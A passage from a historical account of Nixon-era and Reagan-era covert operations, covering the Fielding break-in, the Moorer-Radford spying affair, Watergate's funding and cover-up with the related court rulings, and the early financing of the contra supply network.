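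When they returned that evening with Martinez, they found both the building and the office locked. Wearing surgical gloves, they forced their way into the building, broke open Fielding's door and used a crowbar on his filing cabinets. Because they could not hide the entry, they followed Hunt and Liddy's instructions and scattered pills and papers to make it look as if an addict had been searching for drugs.

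They told Hunt that they had not found Ellsberg's file. Fielding later said that the file had been in the office, and that he found it on the floor the next morning and could see that someone had been through it. The sources don't show which account is correct. If Fielding was right, the burglars either missed the file or did not report finding it. The payment suggests that they did not act for money. According to *United States v. Bernard L. Barker*, the appeals court's ruling on Barker and Martinez, the two men received their travel and living expenses and $100 for lost income.

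Hunt and Liddy reported the failure to Krogh and Young, and Krogh told Ehrlichman. Hunt and Liddy wanted to try again at Fielding's home, but Ehrlichman refused. He later said that the break-in went well beyond anything he had authorised. But he did not report it to the police or dismiss anyone, which left Hunt and Liddy free to move on to other work for Nixon's re-election. That September, Ehrlichman told Nixon about a "little operation" in Los Angeles which had been aborted and which was "better that you don't know about". This protected Nixon's deniability, because he learned that something had happened but not the details.

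### The yeoman in the liaison office

Nixon remained proud of the unit's search for the source of a leak to the columnist Jack Anderson. In December 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Anderson published excerpts from secret NSC minutes. The United States was publicly neutral, but the minutes showed that Nixon wanted to favour Pakistan. The Plumbers soon suspected Charles Radford, a 28-year-old Navy yeoman who knew Anderson through their church. Radford worked as a stenographer and courier in the office that connected the Joint Chiefs of Staff with the NSC staff.

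In a polygraph test on 16 December, Radford denied giving Anderson anything, and the examiners thought he was lying. He then broke down over a different question and, once his superior had cleared him to talk, said he had been secretly copying the NSC's papers for the military, which the investigators had not been looking for. According to the State Department, he had worked in the liaison office since September 1970, where he duplicated documents, and had stolen others while travelling with Kissinger and Haig. The two rear admirals who successively ran the office passed the papers to the Joint Chiefs. Rosen gives an estimate of 5,000 documents in 13 months. Radford took some from Kissinger's briefcase on the Asian tour during which Kissinger slipped away to Beijing to prepare for Nixon's visit.

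The Moorer-Radford affair is named after the yeoman and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. On the evening of 21 December, Ehrlichman told Nixon about it in the Oval Office. Nixon called it "a federal offense of the highest order" and wanted Moorer prosecuted. Mitchell talked him out of it, partly by reminding him that a trial could expose the administration's secret operations in Cambodia and elsewhere. Nixon accepted a quieter plan. Mitchell spoke to Moorer, and the White House closed the liaison office. The Navy sent Radford to Oregon and his superior, Admiral Robert Welander, to a command at sea. The FBI tapped Radford's telephones for about seven months.

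Haldeman wrote in his diary that Welander thought Radford should go to jail, Moorer thought Welander should, and Kissinger thought Moorer should, as FAS's *A Memorable Leak Case* recounts. Nobody went to jail, and Moorer served out his term. He acknowledged receiving papers from Radford but called them useless, and he denied any wrongdoing until his death in 2004. He conceded in a 1974 television interview that he perhaps should have been more alert to where the papers came from, as Fox News notes in *The Men Who Spied on Nixon*. In June 1974 the Senate Armed Services Committee found Moorer "not culpable". Radford and the columnist Anderson both denied that Radford was Anderson's source.

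The affair shows that off-the-books work can cause harm even if the public never finds out. Nixon believed that his senior military commander had received stolen secrets, but he could not prosecute him because a defence lawyer might raise Nixon's own secrets in court. Nixon also saw that he had helped to cause the spying, and said, "I created this whole situation." He and Kissinger had shut the Joint Chiefs out of major decisions, so the Chiefs had found another way to learn about them.

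### The seven missing pages

In June 1975 Watergate prosecutors and two grand jurors questioned Nixon under oath for 11 hours in California. When they raised the Radford wiretap, he warned them not to open "that can of worms". In November 2011 the National Archives released the transcript but withheld several passages as classified. Rosen published the contents of seven withheld pages in February 2026.

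Some commentary has exaggerated the discovery. Fox News had already reported the warning in *Watergate Nixon Warned Grand Jury on Pentagon Spy Ring* when the transcript came out. Two newspaper reporters had broken the story of the spying in January 1974, and The Spectator Australia's *The deep state vs Nixon* (2026) points out that historians have known the outline since a 1984 book. The seven pages mainly add Nixon's own explanation. He testified that he had privately assured China of American support if it entered the war against India, that he had once met Radford on a plane, and that Radford knew what Kissinger had said in secret talks with the Chinese. Nixon conceded that someone could say he had obstructed justice by not having Radford prosecuted. He said he held back because Radford might have revealed the talks with China and the negotiations to end the Vietnam War.

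Rosen presents the affair as proof that a "deep state" worked against an elected president. The dates don't fit the further claim in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seven Pages Of Nixon Grand Jury Testimony Reveal The Real Threat Of the Deep State* (2026) that the Plumbers were Nixon's answer to this deep state. Nixon wanted the unit in July because of the Pentagon Papers, and the White House didn't learn about Radford until December. By then the unit had burgled Fielding's office, and the earlier wiretaps on officials and reporters had been over for ten months.

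It is harder to judge how sinister the spying was. The chief Pentagon investigator compared it to a novel about a military coup. Kissinger, who had wanted Moorer dismissed, told a journalist in 1974 that it might have begun as "bureaucratic gamesmanship" and got out of control. There is strong evidence that the Chiefs received stolen papers, but much weaker evidence that they used them to sabotage a policy rather than to keep themselves informed.

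### How the burglary ended Ellsberg's trial

The Fielding break-in stayed secret for almost two years. In April 1973 John Dean, the White House counsel, told the Watergate prosecutors about it while trying to reach a deal with them. Ellsberg was then on trial in Los Angeles for leaking the Pentagon Papers. Nixon told the Justice Department to stay away from the break-in because it concerned national security. Richard Kleindienst, who had succeeded Mitchell as attorney general, persuaded Nixon that the trial judge had to know.

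The judge, Matthew Byrne, disclosed the burglary in court on 27 April. The government then had to admit that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on one of the White House wiretaps and that the records were missing. On 11 May Byrne dismissed all the charges, before a jury could decide whether Ellsberg had committed a crime. He did so because of the government's misconduct, including the burglary by the unit the White House had set up to deal with Ellsberg.

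No auditor noticed the $5,000. To the police, the burglary looked like a search for drugs, and the CIA had photographs of the scene that it either did not understand or did not volunteer. The concealment held until the secret came out because investigators were working on a different burglary and one of the people who knew about both had a reason to talk.

### Ehrlichman's appeal

A jury in Washington convicted Ehrlichman on 12 July 1974 of perjury and of conspiring to violate Fielding's civil rights. On appeal he argued that the search fell under a national security exception to the Fourth Amendment, which normally requires a warrant. Presidents had claimed such an exception for wiretaps since 1940, and some lower courts had accepted it. He also argued that Nixon had told him to stop the leaks, and that an instruction to reach a goal includes the power to do what is lawful and necessary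 to that end.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument without considering the file's value, and was even willing to assume that a judge would have granted a warrant if anyone had applied for one. The exception, if it existed, required the president or the attorney general to approve the particular search. Nobody claimed that the attorney general had done so, and no defendant disputed Nixon's statement that he had not known of the break-in beforehand. The court thought that officials could not delegate such a power even to the FBI or the CIA, let alone to an improvised unit. It compared Nixon's general instruction to Henry II's complaint about Thomas Becket, which a group of knights took as a request to murder Becket.

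The court wanted a named person to approve each search to "fix accountability". Ehrlichman's way of working was incompatible with that requirement, because he had kept the details from Nixon to protect him and so could not claim Nixon's authority.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey's opinion left open whether a president could personally order a break-in without a warrant. The Justice Department had told the court that he could. The other two judges, Harold Leventhal and Robert Merhige, wrote separately to dispute this.

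Ehrlichman also argued that even if the search was illegal, he had believed in good faith that it was lawful and so lacked the "specific intent" that the civil rights statute requires. The court replied that a defendant can have specific intent without knowing that his act is illegal. The judge decides whether the constitutional right was clear and plainly applied, leaving the jury to decide whether the defendant meant to do the thing that violated it. Fielding's right not to have government agents search his office without a warrant was clear, and the jury found that Ehrlichman had meant them to search it.

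The government purpose that Ehrlichman offered as an excuse was part of the offence. The court explained that if the same men had robbed Fielding for personal gain, they would have committed an ordinary burglary for California to punish. The break-in was a federal civil rights crime because they were acting for the government.

### The burglars' appeal

Barker and Martinez made a similar argument about good faith. The same three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit heard their case and reversed both convictions in *Barker*, with Leventhal dissenting. Merhige reasoned that a jury could have found that Ehrlichman had said or implied that national security made the break-in legal, and that Hunt had passed this on. He thought a jury could also have found it reasonable for the two men to believe Hunt, because the executive has great power in foreign affairs. Leventhal thought that they had made a mistake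 about the law, which is normally no defence, and that their case did not fit any recognised exception.

The different results are defensible. Ehrlichman was a senior official who could have asked the attorney general, while Barker was told a story about a Soviet spy by a man he had known as a government agent for ten years. Still, Leventhal had a point. The burglars wore gloves and scattered pills to mislead the police, which might have made them question whether the search was lawful.

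The reversal also implies that a recruit has a better defence the less he knows and the more he trusts the person who hires him. An organiser who wants willing recruits would choose such people anyway. Hunt recruited Barker and Martinez again in 1972, when he and Liddy needed men to break into the Democratic Party's headquarters.

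## Campaign cash and the Watergate burglary, 1972–1974

Gordon Liddy left the White House in mid-December 1971 to become counsel to the Committee for the Re-election of the President, where he kept using the Plumbers' methods. Howard Hunt helped him plan, and all three men who had broken into Fielding's office took part in a burglary of the Democratic headquarters in 1972. The main difference was that Liddy now had much more money. Colson had needed to borrow $5,000 for the Fielding break-in, but the re-election committee's finance arm gave Liddy about $199,000 in cash.

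The campaign committee was formally a private organisation that spent donors' money, but the White House ran it. According to the House Judiciary Committee, 17 of the campaign committee's 23 senior staff in April 1972 had come from the White House or elsewhere in the administration, and Haldeman, the president's chief of staff, reviewed its budgets and its hiring of key people. This made it convenient for secret work, because Haldeman could tell it what to do, while Congress could not withhold money it did not appropriate.

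### Three budgets for Gemstone

The White House wanted campaign intelligence before it considered Liddy for the work. In August 1971 Haldeman asked his staff for ideas on "political intelligence and covert activities" for the coming election. At about the same time John Caulfield proposed Operation Sandwedge, a plan that included bugging and the ability to carry out burglaries. Mitchell, who was organising the campaign while still attorney general, never made the decisions needed to start it. By November he and Ehrlichman had told John Dean, the White House counsel, to find someone other than Caulfield to manage the work.

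Dean suggested Liddy, and Krogh recommended him as "a hell of a good man". Dean later told Nixon that Liddy had apparently done well on sensitive jobs such as the one at Ellsberg's doctor's office. That burglary had failed, but the few people who knew about it did not want to review it. Haldeman approved Liddy's transfer in writing on 8 December. He also approved a $4,000 raise, despite a policy against raises for White House staff who moved to the campaign.

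Liddy called his plan Gemstone. In late January 1972 he presented it in the attorney general's office to Mitchell, Dean and Jeb Magruder, the re-election committee's deputy director. The $1 million plan included mugging, kidnapping, prostitutes and electronic surveillance. The House Judiciary Committee concluded that Mitchell told Liddy to come back with something more realistic, though Mitchell denied this. In February Liddy returned with a $500,000 version that specifically included bugging the Democratic headquarters.

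In testimony printed in the Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities' *Presidential Campaign Activities of 1972* (1973), Gordon Strachan, Haldeman's political assistant, said that the plan shocked Mitchell and Dean at these meetings and that nobody approved anything. But nobody dismissed Liddy. Dean told Haldeman that he opposed the plan, and Haldeman agreed that the White House should stay out of it but did not order anyone to drop it. Soon afterwards Liddy and Hunt went to see Colson, who telephoned Magruder. Magruder testified that Colson told him to "get off the stick" and get the plan approved.

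The last proposed budget was $250,000, or $300,000 according to some of the evidence. Mitchell, who had left the Justice Department by then, discussed it on 30 March in Key Biscayne, Florida, with Magruder and Fred LaRue, a friend and campaign aide. Magruder testified that Mitchell approved it. Mitchell denied this, and LaRue remembered him putting off the decision.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit accepted Magruder's account when it summarised the evidence in the cover-up case, *United States of America v. Harry R. Haldeman* (1976). Events after the meeting also fit his account. Magruder had an assistant telephone Liddy to say the plan was approved. The next day Strachan wrote to Haldeman that the campaign now had a "sophisticated" intelligence system with a budget of $300,000. Strachan later testified that Haldeman had him destroy this memorandum three days after the Watergate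 arrests.

But Magruder was the source of both messages, and he had an obvious reason to share the blame. The payments are stronger evidence. When Liddy began asking for large sums, Hugh Sloan, the treasurer of the committee's finance arm, asked its chairman, Maurice Stans, what they were for. Stans had discussed the matter with Mitchell and, according to Sloan, replied, "I do not want to know and you don't want to know." Mitchell probably let the plan go ahead, whatever he said at Key Biscayne.

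### From the donors' cheques to the burglars' pockets

The campaign's finance staff had a separate secret to protect, because some of the $114,000 they had received in five contribution cheques had come illegally from a corporation. Manuel Ogarrio, a Mexican lawyer, had drawn four of the cheques on a Mexican bank. He covered them by charging a fee to Gulf Resources & Chemical Corporation, an American company, so that its contribution would look like a legal bill. Kenneth Dahlberg, a Minnesota businessman, had signed the fifth cheque and handed it to Stans.

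In April 1972 Sloan, the treasurer, gave the cheques to Liddy to turn into cash. Liddy gave them to Bernard Barker, one of the Fielding burglars, who deposited them in his own bank account in Florida. Barker withdrew the cash and gave it to Liddy, who took it back to Sloan. The finance staff had used Barker to hide where the contributions came from, and probably did not expect the money to end up with burglars. It did because Sloan later paid Liddy for Gemstone, apparently with some of the same notes.

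The burglars first entered the Democratic offices in the Watergate building around 27 May. James McCord, the re-election committee's head of security, had spent about $65,000 of Liddy's money on bugging equipment and related costs, but one of the bugs was defective and the campaign was unhappy with the results. On 17 June the burglars went back to fix it, and police arrested five of them, including McCord and Barker.

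The men were carrying fifteen $100 bills, and the police found more in their hotel room. Liddy shredded the ones he still had, but investigators could trace the bills the police had found because banks normally record serial numbers when they pay out large amounts of cash. Within five days the FBI had traced the bills to Barker's bank account and identified Dahlberg and Ogarrio. Barker was both the campaign's money-changer and one of its burglars, so his account led investigators from the burglary to the contributions.

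Ehrlichman had insisted that nobody should be able to trace the Fielding break-in to the White House. The planners of the Watergate burglary were more careless. They used McCord, who worked for the committee, so the police needed only his real name to connect the committee to the crime.

### Using the CIA to stop the FBI

L. Patrick Gray, the acting director of the FBI, told Dean what the bureau had found and that it intended to interview Dahlberg and Ogarrio. On the morning of 23 June, Haldeman told Nixon this and complained that "the FBI is not under control" and was tracing the money. He relayed Mitchell's recommendation, which Dean supported, that the CIA tell the FBI to stay out of the matter, and Nixon agreed.

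The burglars' backgrounds made the story believable. Hunt had spent 21 years in the CIA, and he and Barker had worked on the Bay of Pigs invasion. Haldeman told Nixon that the FBI agents on the case already suspected a CIA operation. Nixon said, "I'm not going to get that involved," but told Haldeman to call in the CIA officials and say that further inquiry might expose "the whole Bay of Pigs thing".

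That afternoon Haldeman and Ehrlichman met Richard Helms, the CIA's director, and his deputy, General Vernon Walters. Helms said the agency had nothing to do with the burglary. Haldeman replied that the inquiry was leading to important people and that Nixon wanted Walters to discourage Gray from pursuing it into Mexico. Walters went to Gray and asked him not to go beyond the five men in custody. Gray agreed to postpone the interview with Ogarrio.

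The CIA's cooperation soon weakened. Walters checked the same day and found that an FBI inquiry in Mexico would not endanger any CIA source, and he told Dean so on 26 June. On 27 June Helms told Gray that the agency had no interest in Ogarrio. The two directors arranged to meet the next day, but Ehrlichman telephoned Gray and told him to cancel. Dean asked Walters for help again without success, so he called Gray himself and, citing national security, urged him not to interview Ogarrio or Dahlberg. On 29 June Gray withdrew an order to interview Ogarrio and told the FBI's Minneapolis office to stop trying to interview Dahlberg.

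Helms denied that the CIA had any interest in Ogarrio, but he told his own staff that the agency still wanted the FBI to limit its investigation. He also persuaded Gray to cancel interviews with two CIA employees who had helped Hunt in 1971. That help gave the agency its own reason to keep the inquiry narrow.

On 6 July Gray and Walters agreed that White House staff were endangering the president by interfering with their agencies. Gray warned Nixon by telephone that people on his staff were trying to "mortally wound" him by manipulating the FBI and the CIA. Nixon told him to continue his "aggressive and thorough investigation" and did not ask who the people were.

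In May 1973 Nixon gave a different explanation for his instructions of 23 June, saying he had wanted to keep the investigators away from unrelated CIA operations and the work of the Plumbers. There is some truth in this, since he said on 23 June that Hunt "knows too damned much". But Haldeman had begun that conversation with the money, and the White House kept trying to block the two interviews after Walters had said that no CIA operation was at risk.

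### Paying for silence

Liddy told LaRue and Robert Mardian, who had moved from the Justice Department to the campaign, that the arrested men would keep quiet, but that someone had promised them bail, legal fees and living expenses. Mardian thought the CIA might pay. Ehrlichman approved the idea, and Dean put it to Walters, who refused. So the White House needed a new source of money and someone to deliver it.

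The White House got money to the Watergate defendants through people who already did off-the-books work for it. On 28 June 1972 Dean, with the approval of Haldeman and Ehrlichman, asked Herbert Kalmbach, Nixon's personal lawyer, to raise the money. Since 1969 Kalmbach had been paying Anthony Ulasewicz, a retired New York detective who was not on the government payroll, to carry out investigations for the White House. Ulasewicz now became the courier for the money.

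Kalmbach first got $75,000 in cash from Stans. He got more from LaRue, who took it from surplus cash at the re-election committee, and from a private contributor. Before approaching that contributor, he asked Ehrlichman whether Dean had authority to raise the money. Ehrlichman reassured him and warned that if the operation became public, "they would have our heads in their laps".

Ulasewicz left cash in telephone booths and airport lockers. Between July and mid-September he delivered $187,000, meant for all the defendants, to Hunt, Hunt's wife, Hunt's lawyer and Liddy. Kalmbach then gave his final accounts and refused to continue.

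LaRue took over the payments and gave Hunt's lawyer $20,000 or $25,000. After Nixon's re-election in November, Hunt called Colson to complain that the commitments had not been met, and said that loyalty "is a two-way street". Colson recorded the call. Dean played the recording for Haldeman and Ehrlichman, who decided that the problem was Mitchell's responsibility. Dean then took the recording to New York to play it for Mitchell.

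Mitchell asked about a $350,000 fund that Haldeman controlled, which was campaign cash Strachan had collected earlier in the year. Haldeman first let LaRue use part of it, expecting him to replace the money, and later gave him the rest. By February 1973 LaRue had paid out $167,000.

In March Hunt demanded another $122,000 before his sentencing. On 21 March Dean warned Nixon that such demands might reach another million dollars. Nixon answered that "you could get a million dollars", in cash, and said several times that they needed to deal with Hunt's immediate demand and "buy time". That night, on Mitchell's instructions, LaRue sent $75,000 to Hunt's lawyer.

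The amounts the D.C. Circuit listed total $429,000, or about $450,000 if LaRue's first payment was separate from the $167,000. Even the lower figure is more than twice what Liddy received for the original operation.

Nixon later pointed out that raising a defence fund for someone accused of a crime is legal, while paying for silence is not. But a courier left money in airport lockers, which an ordinary defence fund does not need to do. Haldeman told the Senate that Nixon had said of the million dollars that "it would be wrong", and the jury convicted Haldeman of perjury for his testimony about this conversation.

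### How it came out

Watergate came out through several routes, and each group of investigators had only part of the evidence. Frank Wills, a night guard at the building, noticed tape holding a door latch open and called the police. They arrested five burglars but didn't know who had sent them.

In the burglars' hotel room the police found a cheque from Hunt and a notebook with his White House telephone number. The Secret Service told Ehrlichman about both the same afternoon. The White House staff could not retrieve the notebook, so they changed their own records to show that Hunt had stopped working there on 1 April, and removed his name from their telephone directory. On 5 July Alfred Baldwin, a campaign employee who had listened to the bugged calls from a motel across the street, also identified Hunt to the FBI.

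Bank records were the FBI's best way to trace the burglary to the campaign. The bureau and the grand jury used them to connect Hunt and Liddy to the burglary, but the records could not show why the campaign had given Liddy so much cash. Magruder therefore invented a purpose for the money. He first suggested saying that all $199,000 had gone to security for the Republican convention, but Mardian thought the sum was too large. Magruder then decided to say that $100,000 had gone to protecting speakers travelling for Nixon and the rest to convention security.

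Herbert Porter, another campaign official, agreed to support the story under oath. Dean rehearsed Magruder before his testimony. The investigators had traced the money to the right man but believed a false account of what he had done with it. On 15 September the grand jury indicted only the five burglars, Hunt and Liddy.

Congress could have examined the same bank records. Wright Patman, chairman of the House Banking and Currency Committee, wanted hearings, and on the day of the indictments Nixon, Haldeman and Dean discussed how to stop him. Dean described a plan for the burglars' lawyers to tell each committee member that hearings would prevent a fair trial. The three men also talked about examining members' own campaign spending reports.

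The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the campaign's accounts under a new disclosure law and reported apparent violations to the Justice Department in August 1972. It could not prosecute anyone, but it was outside the president's control. At a news conference on 29 August, Nixon said his administration had control of the investigating agencies "with the exception of the GAO, which is independent". He meant this as evidence that he was not covering anything up.

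The payments created more witnesses and did not satisfy every defendant. Hunt later testified that he had repeatedly lied to the grand jury after the payment on 21 March. McCord was harder to keep quiet. He had warned the White House that "all the trees in the forest will tumble", and a vague promise of clemency did not change his mind. He wrote to the trial judge, John Sirica, that the defendants had been pressured into silence, that other people were involved, and that witnesses had committed perjury. Sirica released the letter on 23 March 1973.

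Magruder, Dean and LaRue soon began talking to the prosecutors. Dean was the most valuable because he had worked with both the campaign and the White House. Even *Statement of Information Submitted on Behalf of the President*, part of Nixon's own defence papers, recorded that Dean learned from Liddy on 19 June 1972 that the burglars worked for Liddy. Dean also testified to the Senate committee. In April 1973 Haldeman and Ehrlichman discussed blaming him for everything. Without recordings, their plan might have worked, because much of the case against Nixon would have rested on the word of a man who had helped run the cover-up.

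The special prosecutor therefore needed Nixon's White House tapes. The first batch showed how easily the person under investigation could interfere with such evidence. In the recording of Nixon's conversation with Haldeman on 20 June 1972, the eighteen and a half minutes in which they discussed Watergate had been erased. In *U.S. v. Nixon* (1974), decided on 24 July, the Supreme Court required Nixon to surrender more recordings.

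The House Judiciary Committee voted on the cover-up article three days later, before seeing the 23 June transcripts. It already had evidence that Nixon had sent his aides to the CIA, but the transcripts showed that the conversation had begun with the FBI's success in tracing the campaign's money. Nixon released them on 5 August and resigned that week.

### United States v. Haldeman

A grand jury indicted seven of Nixon's aides and campaign officials on 1 March 1974. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Colson after he pleaded guilty in another case, and separated Strachan's case over problems with immunity. The other five stood trial. On 1 January 1975 the jury convicted Mitchell, Haldeman and Ehrlichman of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and lying in testimony to the grand jury or the Senate committee. It convicted Mardian of conspiracy and acquitted Kenneth Parkinson, a lawyer for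 the re-election committee.

The D.C. Circuit later reversed Mardian's conviction (Rochvarg, 2012). It upheld the convictions of the other three men, with Judge George MacKinnon dissenting. *Watergate, Multiple Conspiracies, and the White House Tapes*, by Rochvarg, who had worked on Mardian's appeal, examines whether treating the affair as a single conspiracy let the jury hear tapes that may have prejudiced it against some defendants.

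Haldeman objected that the judge should not have let the jury consider "misuse" of the CIA, because the indictment never accused anyone of it. No statute made misusing the agency a crime in itself, but federal law forbids conspiring to defraud the United States, even if no government money is stolen. The prosecutors charged the defendants with depriving the government of its right to have officials do their work "honestly and impartially". They alleged in the indictment that the conspirators had tried to get CIA money for the burglars, and the court held that the indictment also fairly covered the attempt to use the agency against the FBI.

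The trial judge had not defined misuse for the jury. The D.C. Circuit thought he did not need to, because "any use of the CIA to accomplish that end" would qualify. On this reasoning, even an official with authority to instruct an agency can commit a crime by using that authority to obstruct an investigation.

MacKinnon's dissent concerned the separate charge of obstructing justice, which listed cash payments and offers of other benefits and then added "other means", without mentioning the CIA. He thought the phrase should cover only methods similar to those listed. His concern was reasonable, since a vague phrase can let prosecutors add accusations after the grand jury has finished. But the conspiracy charge had described much of the CIA evidence, and the defendants had asked the prosecutors to explain "other means" and then dropped the request.

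The CIA never paid the burglars, and its intervention kept the FBI away from the campaign's money only temporarily. The court held that the agreement to use the agency in this way was still part of the crime, so the conspiracy convictions did not depend on the plan's success.

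## Supplying the contras after Congress cut off aid, 1984–1986

Campaign donors paid for the Watergate burglary, which took only a handful of men. The next large off-the-books operation supplied a guerrilla army, the contras. Oliver North ran it between 1984 and 1986 with the support of his superiors on the NSC staff, using foreign gifts, private donations and, later, money from arms sales to Iran. By the summer of 1986 the operation had its own aircraft, bases and payroll. Congress had no chance to vote on the Menu bombing or the Plumbers, but it had debated military aid to the contras and voted to stop it.

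### What the Boland Amendments forbade

The amendments are named after Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee. Congress passed four versions between 1982 and 1986. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The administration could easily satisfy this by saying it had another purpose, such as stopping arms from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The second was the $24 million cap for fiscal 1984, and the money ran out around May 1984.

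The third version was the strictest. The Independent Counsel dates it from 12 October 1984 to 19 December 1985. It applied to the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities". None of them could spend money that had the effect of "supporting, directly or indirectly, military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua". Boland told the House there were no exceptions.

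Congress then relaxed the ban in stages. In August 1985 it provided $27 million for food, clothing, medicine and other humanitarian needs, according to *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional investigating committees. The CIA and the Defense Department could not administer the money, so a new State Department office did. The CIA could again share information with the contras.

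The fourth version was in force from December 1985 to 18 October 1986. It allowed the limited sum for communications equipment and training, and it let American officials advise the contras, even about delivering supplies. But the officials could not take part in planning or carrying out military operations, or in logistics "integral to such operations".

The Republican minority had some reason to complain about these changes, since advice that was probably illegal in early 1985 might have been legal a year later. But the law barred the agencies it covered from giving the contras weapons throughout the two years from October 1984, though it carried no criminal penalties.

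### Whether the law bound the NSC staff

The committees' majority concluded that officials had violated the amendments "in letter and spirit", while the minority concluded that they had not. Their text names the CIA and the Defense Department but not the NSC, so the dispute was about whether the NSC was an entity "involved in intelligence activities". North argued in court, in line with the Intelligence Oversight Board's view, that the phrase was technical and excluded the NSC.

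The Independent Counsel thought this reading fitted poorly with what Congress was trying to do, because it would mean Congress had taken the contra programme away from agencies experienced in such work but left less experienced officials free to run it.

He also had two arguments that did not depend on the NSC's status. One was that Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, helped arrange military supplies on North's instructions, and the law plainly covered the CIA. The other was that North was a Marine officer whose salary came from the Defense Department. Boland had told the House that the ban covered spending "from accounts for salaries and all support costs". Taken literally, that might stop an officer on the Pentagon's payroll from doing almost anything for the contras. But North was choosing weapons and directing air drops, which the law would cover on any sensible reading.

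The evidence of what Congress intended is better for 1985 than for 1984. The Independent Counsel acknowledged that members had no special reason to think about the NSC when they passed the third version of the ban. In May 1985 Representative Henry Hyde, who supported aid to the contras, told the House intelligence committee that he presumed the ban covered the president, "because he has a National Security Council". In November, during negotiations over the fourth version, Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether it would stop the NSC from soliciting money, and Representative Lee Hamilton said it would.

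The officials' own behaviour counts against the argument that the ban did not apply to the national security adviser's staff. On 5 September 1985 Robert McFarlane, who then held that post under Reagan, assured the House intelligence committee in writing that nobody on his staff had violated the "letter or spirit" of the ban. He did not tell the committee that the law exempted them, and in the same letter he falsely denied that North had raised money or given the contras tactical advice.

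### Selling arms through a broker

According to the Independent Counsel's *The Flow of Funds*, CIA director William Casey brought North and Richard Secord together in 1984, when the administration expected to lose its funding for the contras. North later testified that Casey wanted an overseas organisation that was "self-financing, independent of appropriated monies". Casey had died by then and could not confirm or dispute this.

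Saudi Arabia had begun giving the contras $1 million a month in mid-1984, and it doubled the amount in 1985, for a total of $32 million. Most of this money went through Adolfo Calero, the political leader of the FDN, the largest contra force. In the autumn of 1984 North introduced him to Secord, who offered to find him weapons.

At this stage the arrangement was relatively easy to defend. A foreign government gave money to the contras, who chose what to buy from a private dealer. But the dealer was making large profits, which the Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances* calculated from the books of Compagnie de Services Fiduciaires, the Swiss firm that managed Secord's and Albert Hakim's accounts. The percentages below are based on those figures.

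| Order | Price to the contras | Profit | Profit as share of price | Mark-up on costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, from November 1984 | $2.3 million | $720,400 | 31% | 46% |
| Second, from January 1985 | $1.235 million | $310,840 | 25% | 34% |
| Third, from March 1985 | $6.407 million | about $1.55 million | 24% | 32% |

The first order went through a Canadian firm, which used a Portuguese supplier called Defex to buy a shipload of Chinese weapons. The head of the Canadian firm took a third of the profit. Thomas Green, the Washington lawyer who had introduced Secord to the firm, took another third, and Secord and Hakim split the rest.

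The shipment was late, and Secord wanted to stop sharing the profits with the other two men. He recruited Thomas Clines, a former CIA officer who knew the owner of Defex, so that he could deal with the supplier directly. From then on Secord and Hakim each generally took 40 per cent of the profit and Clines took 20 per cent. The mark-up fell, but Secord's share rose from about 5 per cent of the price on the first order to 10 per cent on the second.

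The contras paid about $9.9 million for the three orders, of which about $2.6 million was profit. A broker in secret arms deals can reasonably charge for risk, and the contras did get weapons. But North had steered them to this broker, and Secord and Hakim soon worked to hide how much they were charging.

### The Miami meeting

Calero had spent much of the Saudi money on a stockpile of weapons that he could not easily deliver. Some contra fighters inside Nicaragua were up to 30 days from the border by land. In February 1985 North had urged him to set aside $10 million for a logistics expert and an air-supply service, but Calero had not.

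North called a meeting in Miami, which lasted all night. The Independent Counsel dates it to 28 June 1985, and *Iran-Contra Affair* dates it to early July. Calero came with Enrique Bermudez, the FDN's military commander. Secord brought Clines and Rafael Quintero, another associate. Secord remembered that North began by complaining that the contras might be wasting donated money, or that "some people might be lining their pockets". The complaint was not about Secord and Clines, though both were taking a share of the profits on the contras' weapons.

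According to the Independent Counsel, North told Calero and Bermudez at a meeting that they would no longer decide which arms to buy or from whom. The congressional committees thought he had made this decision but had not announced it there. Within weeks, Hakim opened a Geneva account for a company called Lake Resources, and North directed almost all new donations into it. Secord's group would choose and deliver the weapons.

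This change made the operation much harder to defend. Until then, North had put the contras in touch with an arms dealer, and they had spent their own money. Now an American official controlled their weapons supply through companies that Congress did not know about.

The participants also agreed to open a second front in southern Nicaragua, along the border with Costa Rica, so that the Sandinistas could not concentrate their forces in the north. Neighbouring countries were reluctant to let supplies cross their borders by land, so the southern fighters would depend on air drops.

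It is unclear who authorised the new operation. North testified that he had McFarlane's authority to ask Secord to run it, but McFarlane denied this. Poindexter, then McFarlane's deputy, testified that he knew North was going to talk to Secord about a "more professional logistics support operation". President Reagan did not sign a finding for it.

### A shell company with the supplier's name

After the Miami meeting, Secord and Hakim worried that Defex, their supplier in Portugal, might offer the contras similar weapons at "significantly lower prices" and tell them that the Enterprise had been keeping a large commission. Willard Zucker, the American lawyer in Geneva who managed their accounts, described this concern in a memorandum of 8 July 1985.

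Zucker solved this by creating a Liberian shell company called Defex S.A. The Enterprise was then receiving the contras' payments through a company called Energy Resources, which would pay the real Defex for the weapons and send the Enterprise's profit to the Liberian Defex. If anyone asked where the money had gone, the partners could produce bank notices of payments to "Defex" and for shipping that added up to roughly what the contras had paid, so the mark-up would look like part of the supplier's price.

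More than $3 million passed through the shell company's account between July 1985 and August 1986. The partners also used it when they emptied Energy's account into Lake Resources that summer, which made the earlier payments harder to trace. According to the Independent Counsel, they also wanted to avoid income tax.

Zucker designed these records to deceive the contras, the people the operation was supposed to help, whereas the Cambodia planners had falsified records to deceive Congress and the press. Neither Congress nor the contras could audit Secord's group, and North, who directed the operation, could not ask the government's accountants to do it.

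### Taiwan, Brunei and the tax-exempt fund

The Saudi money had nearly run out by mid-1985. North asked Gaston Sigur, the NSC staff's senior director for Asia, to help him approach Taiwan. Sigur asked whether everything was legal, and North assured him it was. According to Sigur, McFarlane then told him the government could not accept Taiwan's money through official channels, and Sigur thought the matter was closed. But North persisted, and his courier, Robert Owen, delivered an envelope containing the Enterprise's account number to a Taiwanese official. Taiwan sent $1 million in September 1985 and another million in February 1986.

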